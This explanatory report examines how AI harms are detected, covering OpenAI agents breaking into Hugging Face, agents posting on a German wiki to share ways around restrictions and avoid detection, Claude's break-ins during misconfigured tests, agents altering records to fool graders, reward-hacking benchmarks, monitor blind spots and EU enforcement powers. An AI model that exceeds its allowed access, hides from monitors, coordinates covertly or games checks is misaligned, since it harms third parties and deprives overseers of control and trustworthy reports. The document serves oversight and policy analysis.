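Hugging Face noticed the break-in by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The link to OpenAI's agents emerged three days later, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face recognised two of them as credentials that its attacker had taken.

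OpenAI had failed to act on several warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses. A team noticed the internet access more than six weeks before the break-in. The alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, was correct, but staff decided the test did not need to stop. Probing a network may not have looked alarming in a hacking test. In July, staff treated the damage to the software store as a security flaw, fixed it and told the supplier. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand that agents were communicating, or why that mattered.

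OpenAI's staff also searched the training logs after the breach. They found that the main model involved had probed systems outside its tasks more and more often as training went on, and that the training process had sometimes rewarded it for doing so. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Removing impossible tasks is a much more specific correction than telling a model to behave better, and the company needed the logs to identify it.

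OpenAI's 99.9% figure described internal coding, where the company had concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning. The Hugging Face breach began in training and testing, which OpenAI monitored less closely. A company can therefore publish an accurate and impressive figure for one kind of work while barely monitoring another.

Since the breach, OpenAI has extended this monitoring to training and tests. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing is now the default for these alerts, whereas on 27 June staff needed a reason to stop the test. This change probably accounts for more of the improvement than better software does. Because false alarms will interrupt legitimate work, OpenAI can apply the rule only to a narrow set of alerts.

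OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what the monitoring had to find. The page would also have helped only if staff had responded to it differently from how they did in June.

The duty to report such events may not have covered the model that did most of the damage, an internal one OpenAI never intended to release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

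### Break-ins that the victims had not noticed

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own past hacking tests for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, they had found six runs, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

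Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins. In one incident Claude had accessed a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another it had published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems, and then used the login details it collected to get further into a security company's network.

None of these break-ins had led to a complaint, a lawsuit or a news story, so an incident database would have had nothing to record. The evidence had been in Anthropic's logs for about three months when a competitor's admission of a breach prompted the company to look for it. Anthropic acknowledges that it or the partner company that built the tests could have found the problem sooner by monitoring the runs live or reviewing the logs more thoroughly.

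Casual checks would probably have missed all six runs. Someone who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance.

Anthropic's targeted search also missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff found them in August while preparing transcripts for METR, the independent organisation investigating the incidents, and one contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, as it reported in September. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, so fewer than one in a million of the flagged transcripts were part of a break-in.

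The September report also revised Anthropic's explanation. In July the company had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the model, largely because Claude's chain of thought described the real internet as a simulation. Researchers then reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. In the malicious software case, the model still took harmful actions when researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and refrained only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it relied too heavily on what the model had written about its own beliefs.

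One of Anthropic's new offline monitors made the same mistake when tested on the three incidents found in July. It caught two but missed the one with the malicious software, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to conclude that nobody was at risk. Anthropic's live monitors caught these behaviours reliably. A monitor that judges an agent's actions without relying on the agent's explanation would be harder to mislead in this way, but it would lose useful evidence when the explanation is honest.

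### Users' privacy

Companies can search their own tests freely because the tests contain no customer secrets. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts, so a company whose staff read millions of these conversations would invade many people's privacy to find a few harms.

In the disempowerment study, Anthropic's researchers tried to avoid this by using Clio, a tool that analyses conversations without showing them to people. A model rates the conversations, then writes a short description of the relevant behaviour in each. Software groups similar descriptions, and the researchers read a model's summary of each group, which contains invented example phrases instead of quotes from users.

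Giving researchers only group summaries protects users from curious employees, although a machine still processes everything users wrote, and some people will object to that as well. But the researchers could analyse only single conversations, so they could not follow someone whose dependence on the chatbot grew over months. Nor could anyone use a group summary to warn a particular user, such as the man who poisoned himself with bromide, because he would appear only as part of a total.

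A developer can still help users without having employees read their private conversations. Software could detect a dangerous health tip and correct it in the same chat. Human review could then be limited to immediate threats to life, where most users would probably accept it.

### No duty to look, and reasons not to

Reporting laws mostly let companies decide how hard to look for incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but a company can assess a risk without searching for past events. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to monitor those systems in use.

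A company that looks for harms in its own models may find something that it then has to fix, report or defend in court. Galetti's opinion piece *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation* (2026) suggests that OpenAI might benefit from a model design that exposes less of the model's reasoning, because a company need not disclose what it does not know. OpenAI had just postponed its stock market listing. Galetti concedes that the suggestion involves speculation about motives. OpenAI's conduct is also evidence against it, since the company expanded its monitoring of reasoning after the breach and published a list of the warnings it had missed.

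The conflict of interest exists even when developers act in good faith. Developers have a strong reason to search for break-ins, because a victim may discover one and announce it first, as Hugging Face did. They have much less reason to search for harms like those in the disempowerment study, because users don't recognise these harms and sometimes give the responses a thumbs-up. Anthropic published that study anyway, though it had no obligation to do so.

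Outside checks on the monitoring would reduce the conflict. Companies already test their monitors with *synthetic attacks*, transcripts that staff write or generate to imitate a misbehaving agent, and count how many the monitor flags. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper by researchers working with GovAI, argues that the published results don't allow outsiders to judge whether the whole process works. Anthropic reports how many synthetic attacks its monitors flag, but not how many then pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious cases. A hospital would have the same problem if it checked its chart reviews only against the few injuries that staff had already reported.

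The researchers want companies to publish a figure for each step, along with the delay before detection. Suppose a company monitors 99.9% of its agents' transcripts, its monitor flags 90% of attacks, later filters pass half of those to a person, and reviewers recognise 80% of the attacks they see. Coverage is then 0.999 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 36%. A company that published only the first two figures would appear to catch about 90% of attacks.

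Some of this information would help an attacker, or an agent trying to avoid detection. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers therefore propose that companies publish summary figures and give the full data to an official auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, plans to publish draft voluntary standards on monitoring, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. In a letter to the prime minister published on 30 November 2026, AISI's leaders warned that developers set their own limits on acceptable risk and that outsiders often can't check whether developers keep to those limits.

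### Models that leave no logs

Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. Once a user runs such a model on their own computer, the developer receives no logs and can't fix faults in copies already in use. Capabilities reach downloadable models soon after they appear in closed ones. AISI found that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

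Many people use downloadable models through a cloud service or an employer, and whoever runs the model can keep and monitor logs. Developers can also search for dangerous behaviour before they publish a model. What they learn from monitoring closed models also helps, since downloadable models may well be capable of the same behaviour within a year. But when someone runs a model privately, any harm has to be found through the traces it leaves elsewhere, such as a victim's server records.

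### Systems that are becoming harder to monitor

Even full logs help only if a monitor can tell from them what a system is doing. AISI calls this property *monitorability*. In May 2026 it warned that monitorability was likely to erode, and it has since tracked it when testing new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the features that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), published with the paper on 2 December, argues that oversight matters more because developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended.

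Agents may also interfere with the evidence. OpenAI found that the models behind the Hugging Face breach had sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating from automatic graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its monitors read, and it found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Keeping logs out of an agent's reach is a fairly simple precaution, but judging whether a model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing is much harder. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

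If monitorability keeps falling, the number of flags will become a worse guide to safety. A company that records half as many flags next year might have a better-behaved model or a less effective monitor. Rerunning a fixed set of synthetic attacks would help distinguish the two. If the monitor catches as many as before, the model has probably improved, provided the attacks still resemble what the new model would do.

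## Searches and tests by outside researchers

People outside an AI company can't read its logs, but they can search public websites for traces that AI systems have left, test a product by posing as a user, or collect the accounts that users post online. They can start without a complaint from a victim or permission from the company.

### Thousands of posts on a German wiki

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, four researchers began to look for other agents on the internet. They were Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they asked Kimi K3, a Chinese language model, what kinds of website an agent could write on if its operator meant it only to read. The model's answer included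 early wikis, sites that visitors can edit.

In late August, searches led researchers to DseWiki, a German programming wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). By then it held thousands of posts under more than 3,700 names. A moderator had deleted many of the pages, so the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. AI agents answering timed research questions had used the wiki to share answers and advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions and avoiding detection.

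| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test edits on another wiki |
| 24 May | Agents begin posting on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and clears them as spam |
| 16 June | A surge begins, with about 13,000 edits in a week |
| 19 June | Agents start making backup copies as the moderator deletes pages |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's own network appear on the site |
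| 22 June | The editing stops |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic |
| 4 September | The researchers publish their findings |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the "wiki incident" |

The moderator could see that somebody had damaged the site, which is the step Felstiner and colleagues call naming. The case stopped at blaming, because strange posts on an old wiki look like spam, and a moderator who deletes spam has no reason to suspect an AI company. Someone at OpenAI could have supplied the missing fact in June, but the company did not announce it.

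The owners of other sites had probably stopped looking at them before the agents made any edits, so they wouldn't have noticed the changes. For example, the agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher set up in 2008.

Naming a culprit did not immediately lead to a claim either. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Satter and Seetharaman that OpenAI had not contacted him (*OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*). He declined to say whether he had gone to the authorities.

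### How the researchers traced the agents to OpenAI

About half of the names, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested a link to OpenAI. That is weak evidence, because anyone can choose a name. Earlier in 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, claimed to have 1.5 million agents. The security firm Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind them, and the news site 404 Media found that people could post as any agent.

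The addresses were somewhat better evidence. About 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, but many other companies use it too. The posts also appeared faster than people could write them, and they dealt with the kind of technical question AI companies use to train and test models.

The visits from OpenAI's network are the most persuasive evidence. OpenAI's staff might have visited to look at an impostor's posts, but they could hardly have stopped an impostor within a day.

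The researchers could see only the posts, not the agents' chains of thought or instructions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that they had to make educated guesses, including about who ran the agents. The evidence on that point was strong but circumstantial until OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own.

### Why the counts differ

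Seetharaman and Satter report more than 15,000 edits in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. SiliconANGLE reports roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki and 18,000 in all, while Ars Technica puts all 18,000 on the wiki. These figures mostly agree, since "more than 15,000" is a minimum and the 18,000 total includes posts on other sites, such as Uncyclopedia. The edits began in May 2026, so the dates in both OECD monitor entries are wrong.

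Counts of the affected sites vary much more. Within a few hours of the report's publication, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, was sharing sites it had missed, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. He had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases. A volunteer group called Swarmchasers soon had at least 14 sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 new ones, and Von Arx's group counted 23.

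To identify matches, some investigators looked for identical strings of data, some for similar usernames, and some for posts about the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa. Looser tests find more sites but also produce more false matches. Most of the volunteers' finds were a handful of posts each. Many have not been independently confirmed, and most could not be traced to a company.

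Capture–recapture can't estimate a total from these lists, because the volunteers began with the same published data. The searches show that OpenAI's agents wrote on more than ten sites where they shouldn't have. They don't give a rate, which would also require knowing how many times OpenAI ran such agents. They could find only text that the agents had posted publicly and that the site had kept.

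### What OpenAI knew

The visits on 21 June suggest that some OpenAI staff knew about the wiki almost three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said that OpenAI officials had learned of it "weeks" before the September report. Both could be true if the news took time to move up the company.

OpenAI said it had treated the agents' behaviour as a research matter, not a security breach, and considered it similar to examples it had already published. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the statement, in which the company also conceded that it needed to expand its disclosure practices. Four people told Seetharaman and Satter that others at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false.

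Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, calls OpenAI's silence about the wiki a cover-up. He points out that the company left it out of its technical report of 26 August and out of its reply to a congressional letter five days later, although one question in the letter seemed to call for it. Casar, the Texas congressman who had sent that letter with a colleague, wrote again to note that a footnote in the reply acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities" from May, but that OpenAI had still not said how often its models had reached the internet without permission. Outsiders can't calculate the rate of such incidents, and that number would be a good start.

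The European Commission would not say when it received OpenAI's report on the wiki (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*), so the public can't tell whether the Commission knew before the researchers published.

Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki. That seems too confident, since OpenAI's staff had other warnings and let the hacking tests continue. But a public disclosure would have put more pressure on them than an internal alert, and companies such as Hugging Face would have learned what to look for.

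### Testing chatbots while posing as a user

Some harms leave no public trace. Kaun (2026) writes in *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks* that a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three classmates in May 2025 after planning the attack in a long conversation with ChatGPT. An attacker has no grievance against a chatbot that helped him, and the people he means to hurt don't know about the conversation. A tester can find out beforehand how a chatbot would respond to someone planning an attack.

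The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested AI chatbots in November and December 2025. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, testers posed as 13-year-old boys and took ten popular chatbots through 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. The testers' messages contained clues to the motive, such as racist remarks. The researchers recorded whether each chatbot gave useful help and whether it encouraged or discouraged the user.

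Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%. Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more than half the time. Only Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76% of its responses.

Meta told CNN that it had fixed the problem since the tests, Microsoft pointed to new safety features in Copilot, and Google and OpenAI said they had moved to newer models. Nobody can check such claims without running the tests again, and a finding about a chatbot may be out of date by the time it is published.

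Gizmodo described the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour. That is fair, but eight out of ten is a large result, and small errors would not overturn it. The more serious limit concerns what the test measures. The number of attacks that a chatbot makes possible depends on three things:

attacks = conversations about planned attacks × share that get help × share where the help makes the difference

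CCDH measured how often chatbots helped plan attacks in conversations that its own staff had scripted. The test can compare the ten chatbots because all were given the same scenarios, and it can show that a company's safeguards fail at something the company says they prevent. If 200 real users a year planned an attack with a chatbot that helps in 97% of cases, it would help 194 of them. But the test can't show how many users actually plan attacks, or how many of the 194 would have found the same information elsewhere.

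### Measuring how often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan tests agents instead of conversations. On 1 December 2026 it launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of 17 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). One measures *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets credit for a task without doing it, such as by finding the answers.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate across 25 scenarios, at 0.8% of runs, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs. Models from Google, Nvidia and SpaceXAI were among those that cheated in at least 10%.

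Even the low rates matter if an agent often has the chance to cheat. Suppose, for illustration, that it has 20 independent chances a day. At a rate of 0.8%, the probability that it cheats at least once that day is 1 − 0.992²⁰, or about 15%. At 4.1%, it is about 57%. Gray Swan can measure how often an agent cheats when it has the chance, but counting the chances would require watching agents in ordinary work.

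The rate also depends on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that CheatBench, a rival benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives Opus 5.5 a rate of 11%, almost three times Gray Swan's figure. CheatBench still ranks it as the most honest model, with the next best at 39%, while Gray Swan ranks four OpenAI models ahead of it. Grok cheats a lot on both tests. Someone choosing a model can probably rely on large differences that appear in both, and should ignore a gap of a few points in either.

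Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI companies, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for the public tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model did badly on cheating, so the partnership does not seem to have biased that result in Nvidia's favor.

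### Collecting what users post

Users often describe an AI system's misbehaviour on social media without complaining to anyone who could act on it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected such accounts for *Scheming in the Wild* (2026). "Scheming" here covers AI systems that act against a user's intentions or deceive people about what they are doing.

The researchers gathered more than 180,000 transcripts that users had shared on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026, and identified 698 incidents. In one, an agent admitted deleting and archiving hundreds of emails without first showing the user its plan, which the user had required it to do.

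Working from transcripts gives some protection against invented reports, because a reader can see the exchange and not just the user's description of it. But people can fake a screenshot or crop out the instruction that prompted the behaviour. To be more certain, a researcher would have to ask the user for the full log or the developer for its copy, which would be impractical for every post.

The researchers also tested whether the number of incidents was rising only because people were more interested in the subject. Between the first and last months of the study, incidents rose almost fivefold while general discussion on X about scheming less than doubled, so attention alone probably doesn't explain the increase. But many more people began using agents in those months, and the study didn't measure usage, so it can't show whether the agents themselves became worse.

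The 698 cases also can't include deception that users never discovered, because those users had nothing to post. People who share transcripts on X are likely to be more technical than most users, so the collection probably has too many cases involving software agents and too few involving, say, benefits assessments.

### What stands in the way

Testing a model's safeguards usually means trying to get past them, which AI companies' terms of service tend to forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) reported that some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action for work done in good faith. A company can't easily distinguish a researcher from an attacker, so it may close a researcher's account only to enforce a rule against misuse, but this still stops the research.

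X sued CCDH in 2023 over its reports on hate speech, alleging among other things that it had collected data in breach of the platform's terms. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and concluded that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech. A university student with the same findings might reasonably have decided not to publish them because of the risk of being sued.

Outside researchers also cannot read other people's private chats. According to a CCDH summary reposted in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, OpenAI's staff had flagged and banned the ChatGPT account of the suspect in a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but had not alerted the police. Outside testers could have shown that ChatGPT sometimes helps people plan violence, but they could not have known that this user existed.

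Outside testers have even less access to a company's internal systems, because they can open accounts only for products that are on sale.

### Somewhere to report a flaw

A researcher who finds a problem may have nobody to tell. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting AI flaws like the one software companies use for security bugs. The researcher tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the flaw, and then publishes the findings.

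Outside researchers sometimes report flaws to AI companies before publishing them. In 2023, researchers found that a simple repetitive request made ChatGPT reproduce parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. This worked because they knew whom to contact and the flaw resembled a security bug. It is less obvious where to send evidence that a chatbot encourages delusions.

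Longpre and colleagues make three proposals:

- Researchers should use a standard form for flaw reports and follow agreed rules of conduct.
- Developers should run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw, and should promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules.
- A shared body should pass each report to everyone it may concern, since a flaw in one model often exists in others.

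The third proposal would help with a problem that a company can't solve alone. If one developer's chatbot has a flaw, its competitors would ordinarily learn of it from the news. The scheme's weakness is that a developer could accept a report and do nothing, so researchers must remain free to publish after a fixed period. The programmes also help only people who have already found a flaw. A moderator who thinks DseWiki has a spam problem, for example, would not file an AI flaw report.

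### Access to data under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data that a company has not published. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and will publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the request to the company. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to fundamental rights or to the protection of minors.

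The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. A separate provision gives researchers, including those at nonprofits, access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that kind of access.

Such data could supply the denominators that searches and tests lack. Researchers could count how many conversations mention a planned attack, in how many of those the chatbot helps, and how both numbers change after an update. But most chatbots fall outside the Act. Kaun explains that it covers generative AI only when a very large platform or search engine builds it in, and that chatbots on their own don't count as platforms because they don't spread information to the public. In March 2026 the Commission was considering designating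 ChatGPT as a search engine. Kaun argues that this would cover only the part of ChatGPT that searches the web, and wants lawmakers to create a category for chatbots.

A new category would give outside researchers access to records of what a service does with its users, but probably not to records of agents that a company runs for its own training and tests, such as the agents that wrote on DseWiki.

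## Bodies that can open an inquiry without a complaint

Outside researchers can find an agent's posts on an abandoned wiki, but they can't make the developer hand over the agent's logs. Some public bodies can. Many of them may also open an own-motion inquiry, one that starts without a complaint, so they could in principle reach a harm that no victim has noticed. Five conditions have to hold:

1. *Remit*: the law allows the body to examine this organisation and this kind of harm.
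2. *Signal*: something draws the body's attention to the harm, such as a news story, a tip or a company's own report.
3. *Trigger*: the law lets the body act on that kind of signal.
4. *Evidence*: the body can compel the company to produce its records.
5. *Staff*: managers decide to spend people's time on the case.

If any one of these is missing, the harm stays hidden. A regulator can't examine a chatbot outside its remit, even with a thousand investigators, and it won't find harm within its remit if its staff spend the year on other cases.

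### Remits and powers compared

| Body | Can it start without a complaint? | Remit | Can it compel evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most courts | No | The dispute the parties bring | Yes |
| India's Supreme Court and High Courts | Yes | Mainly constitutional rights | Yes |
| UK Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman | No | Government departments and the health service in England | Yes |
| European Ombudsman | Yes | The EU's own institutions | Yes, from those institutions |
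| EU data protection authorities | Yes | Use of personal data | Yes, including access to premises |
| EU AI Office | Yes | General-purpose models, AI systems built by the model's own developer, and AI inside the largest platforms | Yes, but it can inspect premises only in cases about AI systems |
| National market surveillance authorities | Yes | Most other AI systems | Yes |
| National fundamental-rights bodies | Depends on the country | Rights such as non-discrimination | Documents that the AI Act requires |
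| US Federal Trade Commission | Yes | Unfair or deceptive business practices, and competition | Yes, even from companies it doesn't suspect |
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Yes | Services where users share content, search services and pornography sites | Yes |
| Meta's Oversight Board | No | Meta's decisions on posts and accounts | No |

India's higher courts can open cases on their own motion (*suo motu*), whereas judges usually wait for someone to bring a case. In July 2025 the Supreme Court opened one after a newspaper reported on stray dogs biting children in Delhi. A judge could do the same over a report about a chatbot. But the judge would not learn of a harm that no journalist had covered, and an incident database would not include it either.

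The UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman can't start an investigation on its own initiative. Under the 1967 Act that created the parliamentary half of the office, it can investigate a department only when a member of the public complains and an MP passes the complaint on. If a benefits agency's software underpaid 10,000 people by a few pounds a week and they all trusted the calculation, the Ombudsman would have the remit to investigate and the power to demand the agency's records, but it couldn't begin without a complaint. Wales and Northern Ireland have given their own ombudsmen the power to start inquiries, so the restriction is a political choice.

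The European Ombudsman can start an inquiry whenever it sees grounds for one, but only into the EU's institutions. It could examine whether the Commission had supervised chatbot companies properly, but it could not investigate the companies themselves.

Data protection authorities probably have the widest practical reach in Europe, because almost every AI product that deals with people processes personal data. Article 57 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, makes investigation one of their tasks whether or not anyone complains. Article 58 lets them demand information, enter premises and ban a company from processing data, which can take a chatbot offline.

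The AI Act adds national market surveillance authorities, the agencies that check whether products are safe. Article 74 gives them access to companies' documentation and, in some cases, source code. Article 79 requires them to evaluate an AI system when they have sufficient reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 77 helps bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, obtain documents that the Act requires companies to keep. An equality commission could use those documents to check whether a hiring program marks down older applicants. But most of the documentation duties concern high-risk systems, so for hiring software they will not apply until December 2027.

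In the United States, section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order companies to answer detailed questions about their business even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the FTC needs clearance from the White House budget office to question ten or more companies, so these inquiries tend to cover only a few.

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people post. It chooses its cases from users' appeals and Meta's referrals. It relies on Meta for evidence, and Meta can decline to answer its questions.

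### The AI Office's first requests

Until August 2026 the AI Office depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model GPT-5.5 Cyber, while Anthropic had made no such offer after "four to five meetings" about its Mythos model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. Since 2 August the Office has been able to demand information from model developers and have the Commission fine those that refuse.

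The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information about three weeks later, without needing a complaint. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. One set of questions went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. Another went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, was already reporting the requests on 26 August.

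These requests rest on Article 91 of the AI Act. Each one must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information requested, set a deadline and warn of the fines, according to the marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI (July 30 2026)* (2026). A company that ignores a request or misleads the Commission risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission may ask for access to source code, according to its *Article 92* page. It can then request measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model.

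Mätzler notes that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, though any answer it gives must be accurate. Article 91 doesn't give model developers that choice, so they should not rely on the title.

The agent break-ins gave the Office something more specific to ask about. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express) reports that, according to Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic told them about the incidents before the public knew. Both companies supplied documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and turned to formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

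On 6 November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She attributed this to companies sometimes not knowing what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

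The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

Anthropic's first search of its own logs missed one of its four break-ins. To check such a search, the Office would need the logs, but its powers differ between AI systems and the models underlying them. For systems under its supervision, the new Article 75a, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, lets officials enter premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to keep its data. For models, the Office can request documents and conduct technical evaluations. An evaluation can show how a model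 behaves when tested, but it is a poor way to discover what an agent did months earlier.

The Office could argue that an agent is a system, because it combines a model with tools and instructions that let it act. OpenAI and Anthropic could reply that neither set of powers applies to a test.

### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Most of the break-ins happened during training or testing. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the exemption ends when a company starts using a system internally. On that reading, the Act covers an agent that writes code for the developer's staff, but not a model still being tested before its first use.

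A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

However, an escape doesn't obviously turn a test into a release. The Act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it for the first time in the course of business, and an agent that breaks into a company supplies nothing to it. Article 2(8) withholds the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing that a company deliberately sets up outside the laboratory.

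Article 55 gives the Commission a stronger legal basis. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that stem from developing those models, as well as from selling them. That duty would have little effect if it began only on release day. Bloomberg's sources described this approach, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat a company's later work on a model as part of the same model's life, which would help link an unreleased version to one already on sale. But guidelines don't bind the courts, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

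Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape. Only the EU's courts can settle that question. If they reject the Commission's reading, the AI Office will have a signal, investigators and the power to demand answers, but no authority over the stage of development at which these agents did their damage. Data protection authorities might still be able to investigate part of the case, because one of Claude's break-ins reached a database of real data. They could ask about any personal information in it, but not about how the company had contained its agents.

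### Alerts from the scientific panel

The AI Act also creates a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, an alert must include a contact at the developer, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and any other information the panel considers relevant, which may include information its experts gathered themselves.

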